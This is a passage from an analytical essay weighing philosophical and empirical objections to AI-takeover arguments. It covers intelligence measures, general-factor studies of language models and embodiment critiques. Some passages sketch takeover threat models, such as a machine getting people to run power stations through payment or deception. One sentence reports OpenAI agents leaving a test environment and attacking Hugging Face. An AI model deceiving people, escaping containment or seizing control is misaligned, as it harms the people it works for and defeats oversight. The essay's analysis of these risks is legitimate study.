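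The critics' view offers some comfort if specializing in one task means losing ability at others. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building separate expert systems and deliberately engineering how they are combined, and a program that can only fold proteins is unlikely to take over the world. But companies are free to ignore that recommendation. The adaptable system that the same paper sets as a goal could also learn the skills needed for a takeover, since people can learn them.

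LeCun bases his own reassurance on a different claim, saying on the podcast that "It's not because something is intelligent that it wants to dominate", according to The Decoder. If other minds need not resemble human ones, it would be a mistake to assume that they share the human appetite for power, but also to assume that they share the human reluctance to do harm.

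## Can all minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Yudkowsky's line from the village idiot to Einstein and beyond depends on the linear model of intelligence. It could be sound even if humans are neither the peak of intelligence nor the right measure of it. The best case for the linear model comes from two computer scientists who tried to define a scale for all minds without mentioning humans.

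### A measure without humans in it

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what the definitions had in common. Most described an individual pursuing goals in surroundings not fully known in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then expressed it mathematically.

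In their framework, each time an agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, and the coins and the payout are the environment. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

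The universal intelligence of an agent is its expected success in every possible environment, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
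- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
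- Υ(π) is the agent's final score.

An environment with a 10-bit program therefore has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 30-bit program has about a millionth of that weight. Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter chose to weight by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody marks that as correct. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

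The low end of the resulting ranking is sensible. An agent that acts at random scores very low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that only records which actions have earned rewards scores higher than Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. They suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialized for the human senses, a view close to LeCun's.

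Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can calculate K exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that this makes it hard to build a practical test. But a scale of intelligence could exist even if people could only estimate positions on it. Mathematicians, for example, have a precise definition of a random sequence, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. The more serious difficulty is that the formula defines a different scale for each reference machine.

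### How far the ranking depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Chess takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for it, but thousands in another. Legg and Hutter knew this and thought the effect was small. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a translation program, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, however complex the thing described. However, an environment's weight shrinks exponentially with the length of its program, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

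Hutter himself helped to show how much the choice of reference machine can distort the ranking. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) imagined an environment in which one opening action leads to no reward ever again and any other leads to full reward forever. They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. If AIXI's first action is the one that ends all reward, AIXI scores almost 0, while any agent that opens differently scores almost 1. With a more elaborate environment of the same kind, which punishes every departure from a given pattern of behaviour, they could put any computable agent near the top of the ranking, including one that does nothing.

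A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI nearly certain from the start that deviating from some routine will lead to permanent misery. AIXI then never deviates, so it never discovers its mistake. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a program that only predicts a sequence makes at most a fixed number of extra errors under a different machine, but no such guarantee is possible for AIXI.

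Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural. A defender of the measure could ask for a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to define "natural". One could require that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short translation programs, but the choice would then depend on which machine counts as ordinary. This requirement also wouldn't exclude all the troublesome machines. For example, a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine unless its prospects fall below a thousandth of the maximum reward needs at most ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

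Basing the weights on simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### An example with three agents

The problem of weights arises even with two environments. In the table, agent A does very well in the first environment and badly in the second, where agent B does better. Agent C does better than either of them in both environments.

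| Agent | Success in environment 1 | Success in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

With the first set of weights, A's score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and A beats B. When the weights are reversed, B beats A, although neither agent has changed. They tie when the first environment's weight is about 0.545. Whether A or B counts as more intelligent therefore depends on which environment matters more, and the scores don't determine that. C wins under any positive weights, so people can agree that C comes first even if they disagree completely about the weights.

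Leike and Hutter proved that comparisons like C's, which need no weights, can't rank all minds if every computable environment counts. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards what it does and punishes a rival at a point where the rival acts differently, so no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. C's clear victory depends on a limited list of environments. This method therefore can't produce a universal ranking, but comparisons for a particular purpose remain possible, because the purpose determines which environments to include.

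### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a similar case without the mathematics in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, but they deny that there is any principled way to list all the goals and environments and weigh them against each other. One researcher might sort tasks into types, give each type a weight and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. Another could build an equally plausible model and get a very different number. Both would have to decide how much picking out objects in a cluttered room counts compared with solving a verbal puzzle. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what most human minds do.

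They also point out that success depends on the setting. People would achieve few of their goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Calling a language model stupid because it fails on a server in the desert with no power would be as unfair as a dolphin judging people by how well they manage in the water.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar a system's intelligence is instead of how intelligent the system is. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it behaves like ours and inwardly familiar if it works by the same mechanisms. Familiarity comes in degrees and depends on who "we" are. A dog's mind is more familiar to most people than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met. It may combine superhuman ability in one field with subhuman ability in another, or produce a superb insight and an absurd mistake within the same field.

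Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is software that labels images. Researchers can make the software mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have taken such failures as proof that the software has not learned the concepts at all. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that these systems respond consistently to real features of the image that people cannot see. People are also fooled by optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

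The idea builds on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe it, she uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. She includes today's chatbots because they surpass people in many ways but struggle with simple tasks such as counting. Engineers would have to make them worse at some things to match an ordinary person. Schneider warns that anyone who expects humanlike AI to appear before superintelligence might be caught off guard.

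A believer in the linear model can accept savant systems, because an AI might pass the human level of overall intelligence without ever having a human mix of abilities. Similarly, hikers can take different paths to a summit, but all of them pass the point three-quarters of the way up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the comparison because they do not think intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

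Their argument is convincing against precise scores and a sharp line called "human level", but less convincing against rough comparisons. There is no uniquely correct basket of goods for measuring inflation, but when nearly everything costs more, every reasonable basket shows that prices have risen. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. They also say that a single number throws away a great deal of information, provided that different abilities are only weakly correlated. For humans, they rely on psychologist Howard Gardner's argument that there are several separate intelligences. But the positive correlations that Spearman found have held up across many tests and populations. For AI models, researchers have measured the correlations directly.

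### Do AI models have a general factor?

These researchers apply Spearman's approach to AI. They treat each model as a person taking an intelligence test, and each benchmark, or standard test for AI, as one part of that test. They then estimate how much of the variation in scores a common factor explains. In human tests, a single factor typically explains 40% to 60% of the variation, according to David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, whose paper *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* is one of these studies.

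David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published an influential analysis in 2024, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarizes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from a public leaderboard. *AGC-Bench* (2026) applied the same approach to tests of creativity.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by one factor |
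|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | Confirmatory factor analysis | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | One-factor extraction | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | 90% |

All four found a factor stronger than the usual human one, though their methods differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The highest figure comes from the smallest sample. Part of the factor's strength reflects the fact that newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the trend linked to release dates, his figure fell from 90% to 77%. That is still a strong common factor, so general progress in the field does not fully explain it.

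Krakauer also suggests that AI models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% from September 2024, when models trained for long chains of reasoning began to appear. The last figure is based on four models, which he says is too few for a firm conclusion. When he pooled the models from all periods, one factor still explained more than 90% of the variation. His data end in 2025, so they cannot show whether 2026 models are more specialized.

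A single general ability does not explain all the differences in models' scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found such an ability, but some pairs of benchmarks remained correlated after it was accounted for, probably because both tests in a pair drew on knowledge or both on many-step reasoning. In the scores left over after removing the common factor, Krakauer found that hard mathematics went together with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, while the two groups were negatively correlated with each other. Some of that negative correlation comes from the method. Each model's leftover scores must roughly cancel out, which with five benchmarks is enough to produce an average correlation of about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The positive correlations within each group are better evidence of distinct abilities.

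In *AGC-Bench*, the creativity factor remained when the researchers subtracted each model's performance on letter-string analogies, a test of reasoning. It also remained when they left out storytelling, and when they repeated the analysis 500 times with 60 of the 83 models. Creativity in these models may therefore be partly separate from reasoning, although one analogy test is a limited measure of reasoning.

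A common factor also doesn't prove a common cause. The models have similar designs and learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say they had measured achievement rather than intelligence.

### How a general factor fits with strange gaps

A strong general factor is compatible with AI being brilliant at some tasks and incompetent at others, because the factor only describes differences between models. If every model scored 40 points lower on pictures than on text, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly, even though every model would be much weaker on pictures.

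Haznitrama and colleagues found both patterns. Besides analysing the leaderboard, they gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use to study human thinking. In one, the subject opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the subject finds one, another appears in a box that has not held one before, so reopening a box where a token has already been found is a mistake. Eleven people averaged 0.96 out of 1 on an easy picture version and 0.88 on a hard one. The models' scores on the picture versions ranged from 0 to 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, and its results varied widely over three identical runs.

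People and models failed for different reasons. People tended to forget which boxes they had opened, and they became almost perfect when they could see a record of their moves. The models had that record from the start but still made mistakes because they struggled to use it. On puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, people did worse with symbols than with pictures, while the models generally did better with text. The best models matched or beat the human participants on the text versions of all three tests. Scores on the picture puzzles barely correlated with the models' average on standard benchmarks, so the general factor doesn't capture at least one ability that varies between models.

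The human samples had only nine to eleven people, and the models are no longer current. Weaknesses of this kind can disappear quickly, as results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, showed in 2026. Still, the study supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that AI systems fail in unfamiliar places. Because of the general factor, though, a single ranking of language models loses less information than they might expect. This evidence comes from systems built in much the same way, so it gives no reason to think that the same ranking could include humans, octopuses and chess programs.

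### Why realists and pluralists disagree about the same results

More benchmark data may not settle whether all minds can be ranked on one scale, because people interpret the data according to what they think intelligence is. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe two positions at the ends of a spectrum. Intelligence realists hold that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Legg and Hutter's measure is a leading example of this approach. Intelligence pluralists deny all three claims. They think there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to the context in which it developed.

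Realists and pluralists disagree about how to interpret animal navigation. A desert ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far and in which direction it has walked. In a forest, where obstacles get in the way, an animal does better to use landmarks. Realists say that both animals are solving the same problem, planning a path, under different conditions. Pluralists reply that observers impose the description "planning a path", and that the two animals have different problems because they live different lives.

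The same disagreement affects how researchers interpret progress in AI. Models improve fairly smoothly as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Realists see this as movement towards general intelligence, while pluralists think developers have become better at passing the tests people chose to set. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, who in 2023 called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI, with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She quoted a remark that claims of this kind are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Mitchell's paper came out in 2021, before GPT-4, so she and Bubeck's group had different attitudes but weren't interpreting the same result. The general factor is a better test case because both sides can interpret the same finding. A realist can see it as a trace of a common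 capacity. Haznitrama and colleagues, who found one, also drew the more modest conclusion that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

Realists and pluralists also tend to fear different things. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists worry most about a superintelligence that pursues its goals across every domain. They look for general methods of alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and favour laws that apply to any sufficiently capable model. Pluralists focus more on harm in particular settings, such as biased software in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation. They prefer rules for each use of AI, as in much of the European Union's AI Act. Many researchers worry about both. Neither fear follows strictly from the position it is associated with, since a pluralist can believe that one particular mix of abilities would be catastrophic, and a realist can believe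 that superintelligence is centuries away.

Oldenburg and colleagues admit that pluralism has a drawback. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that it would be more useful to study other properties, including how efficient a system is, how innovative it is compared with others, and how dangerous it is to them.

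That is a small loss for the takeover debate, because people want to know about the danger to others. A bigger problem for strict pluralism is its claim that we cannot meaningfully compare systems from different contexts. If an AI system tries to break into a computer network that a security team is defending, both are acting in the same environment, and one of them will fail.

### What the objection does to the takeover argument

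The objection applies most strongly to the familiar graph of intelligence over time, in which a curve shoots upwards past the human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence cannot grow exponentially unless minds can be placed in a linear order. Even that order would not be enough, because it would not show how far one mind ranks above another, and a claim that intelligence has doubled requires units.

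Legg and Hutter's measure provides a number, but no agent can score more than 1, because the weights add up to no more than 1 and no environment gives a total reward above 1. On this scale, the most rigorous available, an endless series of improvements would look like a curve that flattens out. Someone who believes in an intelligence explosion can instead measure something narrower, such as skill at designing machines, but then needs a further argument to extend the claim from that skill to intelligence as a whole.

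Takeover does not depend on the graph, because machines would only have to outdo people in the domains that decide a struggle for control. A system that was better in all of them would be in the position of agent C, ahead of humans however those domains were weighted. A philosopher could still rightly refuse to call it more intelligent than a person.

The harder case is a machine like agent A, far ahead in some of these domains and behind in others. The outcome again depends on the weights, but here they are not arbitrary, because they depend on the circumstances of the struggle. The machine's weakness at physical work might be decisive if it needs people to keep the power stations running, but might hardly matter if it can get them to do so through payment or deception. Nobody knows these weights in advance, which is a reason to distrust both confident forecasts of takeover and confident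 dismissals.

Strange intelligence also makes it harder to judge how close such a machine is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel advise against judging a system's overall ability by a single test, whether it passes or fails. A model that makes childish counting errors might still find software weaknesses that no expert has noticed, and one that proves a famous theorem might be poor at persuading people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds and AI systems are built differently. Those advantages would protect people only if they were in areas that matter for control, and if the machine could not fill its gaps with help from other machines or people.

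## Does a mind need a body, a habitat and a life of its own?

A person is a living animal that grew up in a particular place among other people, and an AI system is not. Many critics of the singularity story think this difference matters more than any gap in test scores. If intelligence depends on it, no amount of computation alone can make a machine more intelligent than humans.

Critics who say that a mind needs a body can mean at least four things. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest.

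| Claim | Example | Machines it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The body shapes thinking | People talk of "grasping" an idea | None |
| Meaning needs contact with the world | A dictionary explains words only with other words | Programs whose symbols connect only to other symbols |
| Intelligence needs a body that acts in an environment | A child learns about weight by lifting things | Programs without bodies, though not robots |
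| Intelligence needs a living body with something at stake | A hungry animal that finds no food will die | Everything that does not have to keep itself alive |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next. The answer also depends on whether "mind" means intelligence, agency or consciousness. In this debate, intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals. Agency is acting on goals of one's own, and consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain. A living body might be necessary for agency or consciousness but not for intelligence, and the singularity story depends mainly on intelligence.

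### Animals, skills and robots

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early twentieth century that each animal lives in its own perceived world, which he called its *Umwelt*. His best-known example is the tick, which waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, given off by mammals' skin, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a patch with little hair and starts to feed. The colours and sounds of the forest are not part of its world. Both sides of the later debate can use this example. The tick's body and way of life determine what matters to it, but its behaviour, as he described it, is a short chain of responses that a simple machine could copy.

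The psychologist James J. Gibson introduced the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. The surface of a pond can support a water strider but not a horse, and an adult can climb a step that a baby cannot. Gibson thought that animals perceive these possibilities directly, without first building a mental picture and working out what to do about it. He also held that affordances do not change with an animal's needs, so a postbox offers a place to post letters even to someone who has none to post.

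The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied related ideas to AI, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Researchers at that time mostly wrote out facts and rules for a program to reason with. Drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus argued that skilled people act without consulting rules, as an experienced driver does when changing gear. He also argued that every rule needs a further rule to determine when it applies, and that people escape this regress only because they have a background understanding that comes from having a body and belonging to a culture. He thought nobody could write that understanding out as a list of facts.

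Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, but it does not apply directly to neural networks, which learn from examples. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared their needs, emotions and kind of body. That is a reason to expect a machine to think differently from a person, but it does not show that a machine cannot be intelligent.

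Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), agreed that AI had started in the wrong place, and built robots to show where it should start. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots with no central model of their surroundings. Each layer of control connected sensing to movement. One kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Herbert, a robot from his laboratory, roamed the offices and collected empty drink cans. Brooks argued that a robot that can look again does not need to store a detailed description of the room. He also noted that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to go from those animals to human reasoning, which suggested to him that seeing and moving were the hard part. His robots support the claim that intelligence should be built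 up from action, but not the claim that it needs life, since they ran on ordinary processors.

In the same year Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch published *The Embodied Mind*, which named the "enactive" view of cognition. On this view, an animal's movements determine what it perceives, and its perceptions guide its movements. Through this loop, the animal gradually brings about a world that makes sense to it, rather than copying a ready-made one into its head. The book cites an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein on kittens that saw light only for limited periods. Some kittens walked about, each pulling another in a carriage, so both saw much the same things. Later, the kittens that had walked behaved normally, while those that had ridden bumped into objects and fell over edges.

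The experiment is good evidence that kittens must move to learn to use their eyes, but studying kittens cannot show whether every possible learner has the same need. Varela had earlier worked with Humberto Maturana on autopoiesis, or self-production, which became the basis of the strongest claim in the table.

### What the evidence from people supports

The evidence that the body shapes human thinking is fairly good. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports on a Santa Fe Institute workshop where the psychologist Daniel Casasanto described one example. The sentence "it's very hot here" activates brain areas that control movement when people read it beside a picture of a closed window, because it sounds like a request to open the window, but not when they read it beside a picture of a desert. When asked whether such findings were only correlations,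 Casasanto said that researchers had impaired people's understanding of related words by using magnetic stimulation to interfere with these areas.

Another speaker, the philosopher Guy Dove, pointed out that people easily understand concrete words used abstractly, as in a "body" of scientists or a "family" of technologies. His explanation is that language itself gives people tools for abstract thought. If so, bodily experience cannot explain all of human thinking, and a machine that learned language well might acquire some of the same tools.

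The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued against the more radical views using the example of drugs that block the signals from nerves to muscles. A patient given these drugs cannot move but remains conscious and can think almost normally. Someone at the workshop added that people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, have written books by blinking. These cases refute the idea that thinking consists of bodily movement from moment to moment. They are much weaker evidence about a mind that has never had a body, because the patients developed their abilities while they could move, and their bodies are still alive.

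Lisa Miracchi, also a philosopher, argued at the workshop that meaning depends on an animal's surroundings and also affects what the animal does. Millhouse and colleagues illustrate a problem for this claim with two species of frog that have similar nerve circuits. The same signal means "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other because the two hunt different prey. On the ordinary view, the circuits would work identically wherever they were, so the meaning is only a label that observers add. Miracchi replied that real animals rely on many mechanisms, rather than one isolated signal, and that these constantly adjust to the environment, so the environment is part of the process.

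Her argument is a good reason to study minds together with their surroundings, but it does not establish what sort of connection a machine would need. A camera, a microphone or access to a computer network also lets the outside world affect what a system does next.

### Can an algorithm find a new use for an engine block?

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argued that no connection of this kind would be enough for artificial general intelligence. They used Gibson's idea of affordances to distinguish organisms from algorithms, where an algorithm is any procedure a standard computer could carry out.

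1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things, as when someone mends a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a set of objects, properties and relations that its designers have fixed, openly or implicitly.
4. So an algorithm can find only the uses that already follow from that set.
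5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence, even in control of a robot.

Their main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or store wine bottles in its cylinders, and its corners can crack coconuts. A planning program whose only information about the block is that it serves as a paperweight cannot deduce that it would crack a coconut. The program could do so if it were also given the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when hit against such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. But Roli and colleagues say the use would then be already implied by the facts supplied. They compare a program to a box of Lego bricks, which allows a huge number of combinations, all governed by the way the bricks fit together, whereas a person with scissors and sticky tape can ignore those rules.

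It is very plausible that nobody can list every use of an engine block, but a program does not need such a list to find a new use. A system that has learned how weight, hardness and shape affect collisions can work out what an engine block would do to a coconut, even if nobody has thought of using one that way. It can find more uses as it learns more about the world. Children likewise produce new sentences although nobody has listed all the sentences of their language.

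Roli and colleagues anticipated an appeal to machine learning and answered that designers still choose a learning system's variables and the score it is trained to improve. That is true, but the variables may be very general. A robot's variables might be the brightness of each point in a camera image, and these rule out particular ideas about coconuts no more than the cells of a human retina do. A human brain also has a limited number of possible states, so every human idea could be called a combination in a vast space. Roli and colleagues would object that an organism keeps rebuilding its own parts, but they would then have to show that this rebuilding leads to behaviour that no program could produce. Showing that the behaviour is unpredictable would not be enough because, as they acknowledge, nobody can predict the results of some ordinary programs without running them.

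Roli and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty with a robot that has to open a coconut using only the engine block. By moving at random, the robot might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it would not know that this was more useful to learn than that the block can slide to the left. If success takes several steps and the early ones bring no sign of progress, the robot depends on luck. This is a serious problem for machine learning, but a crow or a chimpanzee faces it too, and Roli and colleagues do not explain how the animal solves it. They say that organisms make meaning, which they call semiosis, but this names the ability without describing a mechanism that a computer lacks.

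Roli and colleagues rely on a claim about goals. Nothing matters to an algorithm, they argue, so it cannot tell what is relevant and has no affordances. Here they depart from Gibson, who did not make affordances depend on what an animal wants at the time. By his standard, an engine block affords cracking coconuts to any robot with a strong enough arm. Roli and colleagues would deny this because they have already said that only organisms can have goals. Unless they argue for that claim separately, their reasoning is circular. The claim is also about agency, and they allow that engineers may build powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" that lack what they call true general intelligence.

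### Do only living things have goals of their own?

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, developed the missing argument from the biology of cells.

1. General intelligence includes setting and changing one's own goals.
2. A system has goals of its own only if it produces and maintains itself.
3. Algorithms do not produce themselves, and their goals come from the people who write, train or use them.
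4. So algorithms do not have general intelligence, and making them larger will not give it to them.

A living cell is an example of self-production. Its metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. These take their working shapes only in the right chemical surroundings, which the cell maintains by controlling what passes through its membrane. The metabolism also makes the membrane and its transport proteins. Each process depends on the others, and if they stop, the cell dies. Staying alive is therefore the cell's first goal, which nobody gave it. Even a bacterium swimming towards food is acting for itself in this sense.

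Jaeger also contrasts computers with living things. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines, but a cell has no such separation because its genes specify the enzymes that read them. He also says that algorithms exist in a "small world", where every problem is defined, while organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading. An organism must decide what its problem is before it can solve it.

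These are real differences. A language model does not repair the computers it runs on, and it loses nothing if someone stores it for a year and then starts it again. If "agency" means what Jaeger means by it, he is right that today's AI systems do not have it. But his conclusion about intelligence also assumes that an intelligent system must set its own goals, and that assumption is weak. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, regard setting one's own goals as a feature of human beings. They say an algorithm that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

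The origin of goals is also less clear-cut than the contrast suggests. Natural selection, not the bacterium's own choice, gave it receptors for sugar and a tendency to swim toward it, much as training gives a network its tendencies. Jaeger can reply that the bacterium's goal serves the bacterium, while the network's serves somebody else. But whose interests a goal serves does not obviously affect how well either can solve problems. An architect hired to design a house may be as good at architecture as one building her own.

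Survival also does not explain the goals people associate with high intelligence. A mathematician who spends ten years on a theorem is not doing it to stay alive. Wanting may have begun with self-production, but explaining how that led to the wish to prove a theorem would also involve memory, language and teaching, among much else. Someone would then need to show that a machine with all of these but no metabolism would still be unintelligent.

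Jaeger accepts that computers can simulate self-producing systems. John von Neumann designed a pattern that copies itself in a grid of simple cells, and other researchers have written programs that rewrite their own rules. Jaeger thinks such simulations will always be incomplete, and expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

He also concluded that AI systems would stay confined to the world of symbols for the foreseeable future, and that people would carry their effects into the physical world. He thought it extremely unlikely that an autonomous general AI would escape the environment prepared for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, although they were neither alive nor generally intelligent. The attack does not refute his argument about agency, but that argument poorly predicted what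 a system without agency in his sense could do.

### Can mathematics capture a brain?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Theirs is the best-known argument that machines will never match people, and its premises don't mention bodies. A reviewer for the blog Astral Codex Ten looked for the best book-length argument against imminent AI catastrophe and chose the first edition (*Your Book Review*). The second edition keeps the core argument, which the first sets out in roughly these steps.

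1. Artificial general intelligence would need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So artificial general intelligence is impossible.

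They also argue that a singularity is impossible, because a machine that designed better machines would need people's help, at least at first, and only a general intelligence could persuade people to give it.

When Landgrebe and Smith call human-level AI "impossible", they mean more than that the technology is missing. They compare it to a perpetual motion machine and to a solution to the halting problem, which would be a program that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. Mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a brain has so many interacting causes that nobody can use the laws of physics to predict what it will do, though they do not think that minds break those laws. They say a method for making such predictions would be a greater discovery than calculus. They think that even the general abilities of a crow are out of reach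 for AI.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that a system that emulated human thinking would also have to cope with the human habitat, a vast and constantly changing range of settings. They cite a 1951 book in which the psychologist Roger Barker and a colleague recorded a single day in the life of Raymond, a seven-year-old boy in Kansas. The book takes some 450 pages to describe what he did and the settings in which he did it. But Raymond had learned to find his way around these settings without being given a description of them. The book shows how much a child can handle, and it leaves open whether a machine could learn to do the same.

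The argument is strongest against plans to copy a brain in detail. Chalmers used the possibility of such a copy to support his first step, and neuroscientists are nowhere near predicting what a whole human brain will do. Even here, the demand for prediction may be too strict. No forecaster can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but a good computer model can produce a year of realistic London weather. Similarly, an emulated brain would only have to behave as a person might, not match what one particular person goes on to do.

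Landgrebe and Smith cite the n-body problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. There is no general formula of the kind mathematicians wanted for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity. Yet engineers calculate those motions in small steps, accurately enough to send spacecraft to other planets. The lack of an exact solution does not rule out a useful approximation. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show something much stronger, that every approximation of a brain would lose the brain's intelligence.

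The premise that engineers must emulate the brain is even more vulnerable. Evolution produced intelligent animals without a mathematical model of anything, and the companies that make today's AI do not model a brain. They adjust a network until it performs well, and often cannot explain how it does so. Landgrebe and Smith reject other approaches to human-level AI, and describe successes such as AlphaGo as confined to rule-bound settings. That description is fair for Go, but it fits less well with the mathematical and laboratory systems that Clark described. Those systems do not prove general intelligence, but they show that the approach Landgrebe and Smith dismissed has succeeded well beyond games. Their theorem-like conclusion depends on that approach being unable to reach human-level AI.

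### Does the material matter?

Functionalist philosophers dispute the claim that only living matter can think, because they hold that a mental state is defined by what it does. A clock can be built from brass gears or around a quartz crystal, and both are clocks because both keep time. On this view, pain is whatever state arises from damage, feels urgent to the system and makes it protect itself, so a system without cells could also be in pain. If being alive matters only because it makes an animal care about certain outcomes, another mechanism with the same effects would be enough.

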